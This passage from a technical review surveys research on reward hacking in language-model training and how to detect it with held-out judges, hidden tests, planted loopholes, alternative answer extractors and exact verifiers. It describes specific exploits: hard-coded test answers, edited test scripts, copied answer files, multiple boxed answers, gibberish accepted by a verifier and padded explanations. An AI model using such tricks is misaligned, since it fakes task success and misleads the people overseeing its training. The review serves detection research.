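By the end of the weak-judge medical run, the panel unanimously rejected nearly two thirds of the new credit. Larger policies did not exploit the judge any less, since for policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters trained against the same judge, the rejected share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

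The rate could rise without any new exploit. Suppose that in every interval 100 criteria switch from unmet to met only because the policy happened to word its answers differently, and the panel rejects 70 of them. If real improvement early in training adds another 100 newly met criteria, all accepted by the panel, the rate is 35%. Once the improvement stops, the rate is 70%. But chance switches go in both directions, so they would not raise the training score. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was back at 0.36 by step 450. The training score rose sharply and kept rising after the panel's score had stopped, which points to real exploitation.

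The flat rates under the strong judge are harder to interpret, because the panel may be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all of these models' grades with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. On macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, the panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3 and the strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.1 to 80.2. There is therefore little reason to believe a panel member over the judge when they disagree. Requiring all three members to reject a criterion makes the measure more cautious. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds for this reason, but that is true only if the three do not share mistakes. The answers the experts graded came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and the panel may do worse on answers from a policy trained against a rubric.

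As a judge of ordinary answers, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, 4 to 6 points below GPT-OSS-120B. In training, however, it gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as GPT-OSS-120B.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort all 53,447 cases of undeserved credit by cause. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer satisfied only some of them. In 35%, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer had said it. In the other 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. These proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for the weak and strong judges. Different models seem to be lenient in similar places, which is a bad sign for held-out judges, and policies can fool those judges too.

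*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested more directly how little a judge's credit can depend on the answer. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 training answers that the judge had credited for some criterion, deleting everything the criterion asked for and leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, the judges still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. Deleting the required content reduced credit by only 11 to 25 percentage points more than deleting generic statements. Some edits may have left traces of the required content, but most probably did not. In the same study, when Qwen3-8B was trained against either judge, its training reward rose while its score from a panel of three stronger judges fell.

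Problems with known answers make it possible to measure the effect of judge strength without a panel. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* trained a small Qwen policy on school maths problems, using judges that could not see the reference answers. With a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the share of test answers it accepted rose from 68% to nearly 100% in 150 steps, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 9%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, accuracy stayed at 33%, but acceptance still rose from 47% to 58%. The policy also didn't clearly improve when its reward was based on the reference answers, so the judge is not the only reason its accuracy stayed flat.

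### Judges that do not see the rubric

Judges that apply the training rubrics cannot find faults in those rubrics, so Mahmoud and colleagues also had their panel judge without them. They used the medical policy trained against the strong judge, whose errors were a smaller problem. For each of 500 prompts, the panel compared an answer from the original model with one from the trained policy. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but the same three models preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without them.

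The judges without rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The trained policy gained about 1 point on completeness. It lost 2.9 on conciseness, 1.1 on relevance and 0.9 on factual correctness, and its overall rating fell from 4.9 to 3.9. Its answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and they contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones.

The researchers think this happens because the rubrics mostly reward including things. Inclusion criteria, such as listing at least three symptoms, adding a disclaimer or using headings, carry 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carry 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The emphasis on inclusion is understandable, because a rubric writer can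 list the facts an answer should contain but not all the ways it could be misleading or bloated. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for their explanation is correlational.

The judges working without the rubric still had instructions. The prompt asked them to rate completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, and to put a short, fully accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. These are reasonable standards, but they penalize the same habits that the rubrics had encouraged, so a different judge prompt might have given a smaller reversal. The effect was much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the judges preferred the original model on 57% of the prompts for which neither form of judging gave a tie, and its overall rating was only 0.24 points higher.

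*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) keeps the judge the same and changes the criteria instead. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded a medical policy before and after it was trained with ordinary rubric rewards. The policy's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on prompt-specific criteria similar to the training rubrics, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had agreed on and training had not used, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. A judge from the same model family as the training judge also recorded a drop, but a smaller one.

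The paper disputes Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation and attributes much of the problem to adding up the criteria. In a weighted sum, an answer that misses the one decision that matters can make up the points with easy advice, such as a reminder to drink water. When the researchers kept every criterion word for word but gave credit only for whole groups of criteria met together, the score on the physicians' criteria after training was 34.9 instead of 26.0. Making the answers 42% shorter raised it only to 27.1. The way the criteria are combined therefore matters, but regrouping them recovered only about a third of the loss. The paper also acknowledges that grouping cannot penalize a fault that no criterion mentions, so both explanations could be partly right.

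The same study had two judges from different families compare answers without a rubric. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge preferred the untrained model.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, one judge nearly always preferred the trained policy and the other nearly always preferred the original. A developer using only one of them would have reached a confident conclusion without seeing that the other contradicted it. In writing, both judges strongly preferred the trained policy, so rubric training does not always make answers worse by this measure. Bansal and colleagues also rescored the answers of a document-retrieval system with two judges from different families that did not use the rubric. Both rated the rubric-trained versions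 higher than versions trained only on retrieval signals, but the gains were small (about 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale for one judge), and each question was run only once.

A single rubric-free judge therefore provides weak evidence. Using several judges from different model families is a better check, ideally combined with expert-written criteria that training has not used. If the judges disagree, as they did in science, someone has to read the answers.

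### A signal from the policy itself

Running three frontier judges at every checkpoint is expensive, and some developers can't do it. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. It measures how differently the policy would answer if it were given the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric included in its instructions. The researchers then compute how probable each answer is under the same policy, with and without the rubric in view. With $\ell$ for the average log probability per token, the gap is

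$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in view. If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3, and a typical token is about 1.35 times as likely with the rubric as without it. A gap close to zero means the policy now answers much as it would if it could see the rubric. With its sign reversed, the gap estimates the per-token KL divergence between answering with the rubric and answering without it.

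In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that rise and then flatten will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run. Under the weak judge, the gap levelled off or reversed in the middle of training. In medical runs with three sizes of policy, the checkpoint where the gap peaked scored at most 0.13% below the panel's best score. The checkpoint chosen by training reward scored up to 1.81% below it, so choosing by the gap helped only slightly in these runs.

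The gap would also move towards zero if the policy got worse at using the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues ruled this out for the weak-judge runs by having the panel grade answers written with the rubric in view. In medicine, these answers scored between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the rubric, about twice the trained policy's highest score without it. But this test relied on the panel that the gap is meant to replace, so a developer who uses the gap on a new task would have to assume that the result holds there too.

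The self-internalization gap is weaker evidence of independence than a second judge because it depends on the policy's own reading of the rubric and brings in no outside information about whether an answer is good. If the policy reads a criterion about drug interactions as satisfied by any mention of the topic, the gap can close without the answers becoming more useful. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) covers a more extreme case, in which image generators train on their own scores, which can rise while an outside panel's average falls. The gap is safer than those scores because training does not optimize for it.

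The gap also does not detect faults in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, it kept closing until the last checkpoint, which suggested that training was still going well. But the panel, judging without the rubric, rated that run's policy below the original model.

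## Hidden tests and planted loopholes in coding tasks

On coding tasks, the second score can come from extra tests instead of a second judge, because a developer can run the program. The developer splits each problem's tests into two sets. The visible tests supply the reward, and the policy can often read and run them. The developer uses the hidden tests only to score the finished program. The hard-coded calendar program, for example, passes its three visible tests but fails on other dates.

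Each of the four possible results has more than one explanation.

| Visible tests | Hidden tests | Explanation without hacking | Explanation with hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The program is correct, or has a bug that neither set covers | A shortcut happens to work on both sets |
| Pass | Fail | An honest program is too slow or misses a rare case | The program contains the visible answers or reads them from a file |
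| Fail | Pass | A visible test is wrong, or only the visible set covers a rare case | Unlikely, since hacks aim at the visible tests |
| Fail | Fail | The program is wrong | An attempted hack did not work |

Ambiguous problems make these results harder to interpret. One contest problem asks for a pair of numbers. For the input 1, any positive number paired with 1 is a valid answer, but the test accepts only the pair 20250126 and 1. A correct program will almost certainly fail that test, so a program that passes has probably copied the expected answer.

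### Three detectors on contest problems

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) measured how well hidden tests detect hacking by giving coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder with the problem statement, a solution template, the visible tests and the script that runs them, and it could edit all of these files. The researchers held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. They did not train the agents, so the results show how finished models behave when given visible tests to pass, not how hacking develops during training.

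The researchers compared three detectors. The first flags any program that passes every visible test but fails at least one hidden test. The second flags changes to the test files. The third is a language-model judge that reads the problem and the final program. The researchers then reviewed the flagged cases and separated hacks from heuristic solutions, which work on many inputs without solving the problem in general.

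Hard-coding was rare on the 145 unambiguous problems. OpenAI's Codex did it once, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI never, though Claude Code also wrote heuristic solutions to about a fifth of the problems. On the nine ambiguous problems, Codex hard-coded answers to four, Claude Code to three and Gemini CLI to two.

In total, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven were hacks, three were heuristics and four were honest failures (three too slow, one missing an edge case). The honest programs on unambiguous problems each failed only one hidden test, so counting failed tests can help distinguish them from hacks. But a low count doesn't prove that a program is honest, because agents often mix hard-coded answers with a real algorithm and pass many of the hidden tests.

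The hidden tests also missed some cases. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions to unambiguous problems passed both sets of tests, as did one hack by each agent on the ambiguous problems. Gemini once rewrote the test script even though its program was correct, and no test of the program could have revealed the rewrite.

The judge did better, and adding hidden tests barely improved detection. On unambiguous problems, GPT-5 as judge missed none of the confirmed cases from Codex and Claude Code and wrongly flagged one legitimate program. This is encouraging, but the data contained only 12 examples of hacking. Apart from spot checks, the researchers read only what at least one detector had flagged, so they would have counted a hack that every detector missed as honest. Gabor and colleagues expect judging to be harder on large codebases than on short contest programs.

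### Why hidden tests share the visible tests' gaps

Randomly splitting tests into visible and hidden sets gives both sets the same blind spots. If a shortcut gives the right answer on a share $q$ of the inputs that the test writer tends to choose, it passes $k$ hidden tests by the same writer with probability $q^k$. For hard-coded answers, $q$ is close to zero, so a few hidden tests are enough to catch them. A heuristic with $q = 0.99$ passes ten hidden tests 90% of the time and a hundred 37% of the time. If the writer never chooses an input on which the heuristic fails, more tests from that writer will not expose it. One of Claude Code's programs searched exhaustively on small inputs and returned 0 on large ones, which works well if most of the large test cases have the answer 0.

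Visible and hidden tests can also contain the same mistake. In one ambiguous problem, the tests required an answer containing 0, although the problem asked for positive integers. GPT-5 added special logic to reproduce the mistake, and its solution would have passed a hidden test with the same mistake.

One solution is to use hidden tests that differ in kind from the visible ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 large programming tasks in which each visible test covers one feature and the hidden tests combine features. On the C compiler task, Codex produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned their stored outputs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure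 kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests.

Zhao and colleagues use "reward hacking" for every gap between visible and hidden test scores, which is too broad. Their review of the programs found that deliberate exploits were rare. In a more typical case, an agent wrote a database whose query features worked individually but failed in combination, so it passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Hidden tests that are harder than the visible ones will also produce a gap when the work is honest but incomplete.

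### How often tests accept wrong programs

Even widely used test suites accept many wrong programs. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Claude Sonnet 4 received each bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the developers' fix, and tried to write a patch that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the real fix on the same inputs and counted a task as hackable if the two behaved differently. By this measure, 22.4% of 49 tasks were hackable. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, the average was 57.8%.

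The first version of the paper gave a rate of 28.6%, which Gupta and Joshi cite as 28.5%. Rajan later found that on three of the 14 tasks behind that figure, the attacker had passed only by submitting the real fix. Passing the tests doesn't show whether a supposed exploit is wrong, so comparing it with the real fix is essential.

These rates describe what the tests allow, not what a policy would do, because the attacker was told to cheat and had seen part of the answer. Without that part of the answer, the stronger attacker's rate fell to 32.0%. Some patches that differ from the developers' fix may also be valid. If only differences on inputs mentioned in the bug report count, the rates are 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

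To estimate how often wrong patches earn reward in practice, Rajan examined 873 patches from the training data of an open coding agent, all kept because they passed their tests. On inputs described in the bug report, 19.4% of the patches behaved differently from the real fix, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of all 873 to be wrong. One of these made an exception for the exact path that the test checked.

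In *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes new tests after seeing each program. It looks for requirements that the program may violate and keeps only the tests that the reference solution passes. A second model then rejects any test of behaviour that the task did not ask for. Of 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks, 34.4% failed at least one of the remaining tests. One program had cut the end off a compressed file because the official test checked only that the file was smaller. Tests written this way can target the weaknesses of a particular program, which a fixed hidden set can't do.

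The two methods give very different results for DeepSWE, one of the five benchmarks. TestJack rejected 43.5% of the passing runs, while Rajan confirmed 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) as wrong. The difference seems to lie mostly in what counts as an error. In Rajan's data, 542 patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference solution on a stated requirement, but only 12 were judged wrong in all three model reviews. The studies also used different models and runs, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, a developer who reports a failure rate on hidden tests should say how the failures were confirmed to be real errors.

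It is hard to write tests that block exploits without also rejecting correct code. When Rajan had a model write tests to block known exploits, the correct fix failed 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result. A hidden set containing such tests would make legitimate programs look like hacks. Running each hidden test on a reference solution first catches tests that wrongly reject that solution, but the remaining tests may still reject other valid ones.

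### Training on leaky tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examines whether training on weak tests harms the policy. The experiment used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which has about 105 generated tests for each of the same problems. Zhang trained copies of a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 problems for 400 steps. The original tests determined the reward for half of the copies, and the MBPP+ tests determined it for the other half. Zhang then used the MBPP+ tests to score both groups on problems outside the training set.

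The original tests gave 8.37 points more training reward, but the group trained on the MBPP+ tests finished 0.20 points ahead on the held-out problems (90% confidence interval −0.42 to +0.74). The leaky original tests therefore inflated the reward without any clear effect on ability.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing views of how training affects such errors. One is that the policy inherits its hacks from the base model and training is robust to them, and the other is that training amplifies them. Zhang's results support the first view, at least for small models and short runs. The share of rewarded programs that failed the MBPP+ tests did not grow during training, and the untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output.

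GRPO explains part of this, because it gives all passing programs in a group the same advantage. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, only wrong programs passed, so the update favoured only them. Each flaw was also specific to one problem, whereas in Egashira and colleagues' experiments a trigger word such as "python" earned reward on every prompt, so the policy had a single behaviour to learn. This difference probably matters, although Zhang did not test it directly.

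The MBPP+ tests also had faults. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that had earned reward from the original tests but failed the MBPP+ tests, and confirmed that only 47.6% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, different conventions or resource limits. Treating every such failure as undeserved reward would have overestimated the number of wrong programs that earned reward by about a factor of two.

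Zhang also found a low-compute way to locate leaky tests before training. The untrained model writes 16 programs for each problem, and the developer looks for problems where some programs pass the original tests but fail the MBPP+ tests. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on these problems failed the MBPP+ tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

### Restating the problem

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026, *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*) studied a shortcut that works on every problem, and in their experiment the gap did grow. The policy reads descriptions of several trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and writes a logical rule that separates them. A good rule might be that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. The verifier only checks whether the rule labels the listed trains correctly, so the policy can also pass by naming each eastbound train, as in "train0 is eastbound".

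The researchers' check runs the same answer on a renamed copy of the problem. For example, train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, while colours and other properties stay the same. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because the renamed problem has no train0. The check also catches disguised lists, such as a rule that calls a train eastbound if it contains any of several cars identified by name.

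They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. When the original verifier supplied the reward, its score and the score on the renamed problems rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept climbing while the score on the renamed problems levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. When the renamed problems supplied the reward, the gap stayed near zero. Rewarding the model on renamed problems is therefore an effective fix, but the developer then needs another held-out check to detect any shortcut that survives renaming.

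Released models also took the shortcut. Out of 1,000 problems, GPT-5 nano took it on 368, GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning effort on 83, GPT-5 on four and GPT-4o on none. Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. Their training experiment shows that this kind of training can lead a model to take the shortcut. The comparison between released models is weaker evidence because the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and because Olmo 3 32B, which did have this kind of training, never took the shortcut.

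The same idea works for some ordinary programs. The calendar repeats every 400 years, so a program that gives month lengths should return the same answer for February 2024 and February 2424. The hard-coded program fails this check. But a program that ignores the century rule gives 29 days for both February 1900 and February 2300, so it passes the check despite being wrong both times. Restating a problem exposes only the shortcuts that depend on what the restatement changes. In the train problems, a rule that listed the exact colours and loads of every eastbound train would also pass after renaming.

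### Planting a loophole and logging its use

A developer can also plant a loophole in a task and record whenever a model uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) did this with text games such as Wordle and Tower of Hanoi, giving each model access to a simulated file system with planted loopholes. In single-player games, these were a file containing the solution and a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, the model could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into the opponent's prompt. Every action passes through the researchers' software, which applies a fixed rule for each loophole, so the record doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

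*SimHack* (2026) applies the method to training on coding problems. A program earns full reward if it passes either the real tests or a weaker check that the policy can exploit. In one version, the prompt says that a function called run_tests() will grade the solution but doesn't show the function, so the policy can write its own. The researchers label every program as a hack, correct or other, so they can track the share of hacks at each training step.

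Logging can also catch hacks that produce correct results. In one task from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), OpenAI's o3 was supposed to search a large log file for certain records. Instead, it found a file of precomputed answers and copied them. Its output was correct and would have passed hidden tests, but the log of the run showed that o3 had read the answer file. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed hacks, but warns that the fixed rules for flagging runs may not recognise new kinds of exploit.

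Planted loopholes are a good way to measure how many hacks a judge or a hidden test set catches, because the researchers know which runs used the loophole. They are much less useful for predicting how often a model will exploit other flaws, because rates for the same model vary widely from one planted loophole to another. These results from Roth and colleagues show the share of three-game sessions in which the model used each loophole.

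| Model | Read the solution file | Exploited the game bug | Read opponent's instructions | Edited opponent's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60.0% | 5.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 36% | 0% | 0% |

The rates also depend on the designer's choices. Models hacked less often when the loophole was harder to find, and most models hacked more often when the game was harder to win. A log records what a model did but not why, so a model that opened a file may have done so out of curiosity.

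A model that rarely exploits planted loopholes may still exploit unplanted ones, because the log covers only the flaws the designer thought of. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during training, despite an audit of the environments beforehand. One dataset revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another exposed the real fix in the project's version history.

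Planted hacks may also differ in kind from those that models find themselves. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found too few natural examples of hacking by research agents, and these covered too few types, so the researchers inserted hacks into 128 of its 169 examples. A detector's score on such a collection mostly reflects the kinds of hack that people thought to include. Some unplanted flaws also leave nothing distinctive to log. In Zhang's experiment, the wrong programs that earned reward looked like honest attempts, and the policy did nothing to obtain the reward except submit them.

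## Re-reading the answer with a different extractor

When a maths problem has a single right answer, there are no extra tests to hold back, but a developer can still get a second score by changing how the verifier finds the answer in the policy's text. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes a typical verifier as a program that extracts the final answer from the text, normalises it by removing differences that shouldn't matter, and compares the result with a reference answer. The code for the first step is the extractor. Running a second extractor over saved outputs requires no new outputs and usually no language model, so it is one of the held-out checks that need the least compute.

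Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 8. The reference answer is 12, and the policy ends its solution with `There are \boxed{12 numbers}, since 12 × 8 = 96.` (The `\boxed` command draws a box around the final answer, a common convention in maths training.) Two reasonable extractors give opposite verdicts:

| Step | Contents of the last box | Last number in the text |
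|---|---|---|
| Extract | 12 numbers | 96 |
| Normalise | 12 | 96 |
| Compare with 12 | Match, reward 1 | No match, reward 0 |

Here the first extractor is right. If the policy had written "so the answer is 12" without a box, the second would have been right and the first would have found nothing. Developers use both kinds. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training a family of open language models, took the last number as the answer to school maths problems and used a more flexible method for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

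Xin measured how much these choices matter by rewriting correct answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection of a rewrite is an error. Four widely used verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they are supposed to handle. Gupta and Joshi highlight the audit's finding that two configurations of the same library, Math-Verify, disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. One configuration looks for formulas in LaTeX, the standard notation for typesetting maths, and the other looks for plain expressions. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the LaTeX configuration's errors.

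The 49.9% figure overstates the problem for a developer who uses each configuration as intended. Of the 31,266 rewrites, 8,313 were in forms that the plain-expression configuration is not designed to handle, such as sets, and it rejected most of these. Real answers also don't contain all these variations equally often. But Gupta and Joshi, citing *Tulu 3*, report that extraction can shift MATH scores on real answers by up to 10 points. Reinforcement learning raised the MATH score of the smallest Tulu 3 model by only 1.7 points, so a comparison between two models means little if their developers used different extractors.

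### Formatting disputes and exploitation

Two extractors can disagree because one misreads the formatting of a correct answer, or because the policy is exploiting the training extractor. Suppose the training extractor accepts a response if any box contains the reference answer, which is 12. A policy that can't solve the problem can box 11, 12 and 13 and earn full reward. An extractor that reads only the last box would find 13 and reject the response. Such responses might be rare at first, but they earn reward on problems the policy can't solve, so training makes them more common. Training doesn't make formatting misreadings more common in the same way.

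The right quantity to track is the share of answers accepted by the training extractor that the second extractor rejects, because the gap between the two scores can grow without any exploitation. If the second extractor misreads 10% of right answers and the policy's accuracy rises from 40% to 80%, the gap doubles from 4 points to 8, while the rejected share stays at 10%. Now suppose the training extractor accepts 80 answers out of 100, of which 60 are right and 20 use the three-box trick. The second extractor accepts 54 of the right answers and none of the others, so it rejects 26 of the 80, or about a third.

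The disputed share can still change without reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to add a box because the verifier required one, and policies that answered in Chinese because the verifier rejected English. Both behaviors would change how often another extractor misreads a right answer. Stronger models also tend to write answers in forms that simple rules can't handle. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based verifiers on answers from a strong 32-billion-parameter model. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were right, but on the hardest set of problems they accepted as few as 78% of the right answers. They missed fewer right answers from weaker models.

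A rising share is therefore a reason to examine the disputed answers, for example by rewriting a sample in the format the second extractor expects and running that extractor again. The answer "12 numbers" becomes "12" and passes. The three-box answer can't be rewritten without choosing one of the three numbers, which the policy didn't do.

A large disagreement between two graders at the start of training is weak evidence of exploitation, and it can occur outside maths too. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested two graders on 450 hand-labelled runs of AI agents doing phone tasks such as updating contacts. When a language model judged the runs alone, only 53% of those it accepted were successes. The figure was 99% for a structured verifier, which compared every action that changed something on the phone with a list of required actions. Swapping one grader for the other would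 change the score a lot even if the agents behaved exactly the same.

Changing only the extractor leaves the errors in the other two steps unchanged. One verifier in Xin's audit accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or above. A new extractor with the same comparison would produce the same errors, so a developer who wants to find this flaw has to change the comparison as well.

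### A model-based verifier and a second reading by GPT-4o

Because rules miss many right answers, Huang and colleagues added a language model to the verifier to judge only the answers that the rules had rejected. With a general-purpose model of 1.5 billion parameters added, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 57.3% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with rules alone.

They then fine-tuned the small model for verification. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. It was a better verifier by these measures, but the policy trained with it reached only 55.6%.

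To find out why, the researchers had the policy answer 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer matched the reference. The training reward and GPT-4o's score stayed close until about step 450. The training reward then jumped, and GPT-4o's score fell steeply towards the end of training. The policy had learned to write a lone "{" or long stretches of gibberish, which the fine-tuned model accepted. These outputs contain no answer to misread, so the disagreement cannot be about formatting.

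GPT-4o was a good but imperfect choice for this check. Its verdicts agreed with those of two human annotators on 1,000 ordinary answers, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.93, but that test did not include gibberish. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which GPT-4o accepted an average of 14.6% of wrong answers that consisted of single symbols or stock openings. At that rate, GPT-4o would still reveal the exploitation, as it did here, but would underestimate it.

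The model's weakness was partly measurable before it was used to train a policy. Huang and colleagues tested verifiers on 13 types of deceptive answer, including empty symbols and claims such as "I know the answer is correct". Fine-tuning had raised the small model's acceptance rate for deceptive opening phrases from 21.7% to 35.0%. But the original model accepted 23.6% of empty symbols, and the policy trained against it did not exploit this. The researchers suspect that the policy was too weak to find the flaw. A bad result on such a test therefore indicates a risk of exploitation but does not show that it will happen.

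xVerify, which gives a verdict without first writing out any reasoning, did best on these tests, accepting at most 1.1% of the deceptive answers in each of the main categories. It also performed well when it supplied the reward in training, with its score staying within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout.

### A task with a computable true score

Huang and colleagues had to treat GPT-4o's score as the truth. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this problem by using a task that involves access rules. These rules decide whether to allow or block an AI agent's request to use a tool, for example to send an email. Each request has ten features, including the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains personal data. The features can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to compute the decision for every combination.

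The policy receives the request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. A good explanation cites the features that caused the decision and no others. The program can identify these features exactly by finding every minimal sufficient reason. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, but would not settle it if any feature were removed from the set. If the rules block all emails that contain passwords, "the tool is email" and "the message contains passwords" form such a set, and the user's role is irrelevant.

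An extractor that searches for fixed phrases lists the features cited in the explanation. The exact score then combines two quantities:

- precision, $P$, is the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason
- recall, $R$, is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites, taking whichever reason it covers best

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The score is $F_1$, minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. For example, if an explanation cites eight features and only three matter, its precision is 0.375. If those three form a complete reason, its recall is 1 and its $F_1$ is 0.55.

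The researchers built seven degraded verifiers by changing one part of this calculation at a time. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against each one for 150 steps and logged the exact score of every explanation without using it in the reward. They then scored each trained model on 96 requests under access rules it had not seen in training.

### Auditing a verifier before training

Arunkumar and colleagues also wanted to know whether a developer could predict the results without training anything. They wrote explanations for 60 requests, including faithful explanations, ones that cite every feature, and ones that cite only irrelevant features, and scored them with both the degraded verifier and the exact one. The selection error is the probability that the degraded verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher, with a tie counting as half an error. The signed gap is the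 degraded verifier's average score minus the exact verifier's. A verifier is optimistic if its gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

The sufficiency verifier shows how a selection error arises. It checks only whether the cited features settle the decision, which is a common way to grade explanations. Suppose that four of the ten features form the only minimal sufficient reason. An explanation that cites two of the four has precision 1, recall 0.5 and $F_1$ 0.67. One that cites all ten has precision 0.4, recall 1 and $F_1$ 0.57. The second explanation is worse, but the verifier gives it full marks because all ten features together always settle the decision.

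The table gives the audit results and the exact score after training, with two values where the researchers did two runs. The score before training was 0.731.

| Verifier used for the reward | Selection error | Signed gap | Exact score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only: checks just the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency: checks whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
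| Recall only: ignores precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Noise: misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse: cannot distinguish related features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated: leaves out one access rule | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model extractor | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

Training against the sufficiency verifier produced the clearest hack. In the first run, the verifier's score on the unseen rules ended at 0.940 while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. One late explanation attributes a blocked email to an intern with no authentication and two prior violations trying to send personal data and credentials to a public website. Only three of the eight features it cites mattered, so the sufficiency verifier gave it 1.00 and the exact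 verifier 0.55. The number of cited features rose from about 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations became slightly shorter over the same period, so monitoring length alone would have missed the padding.

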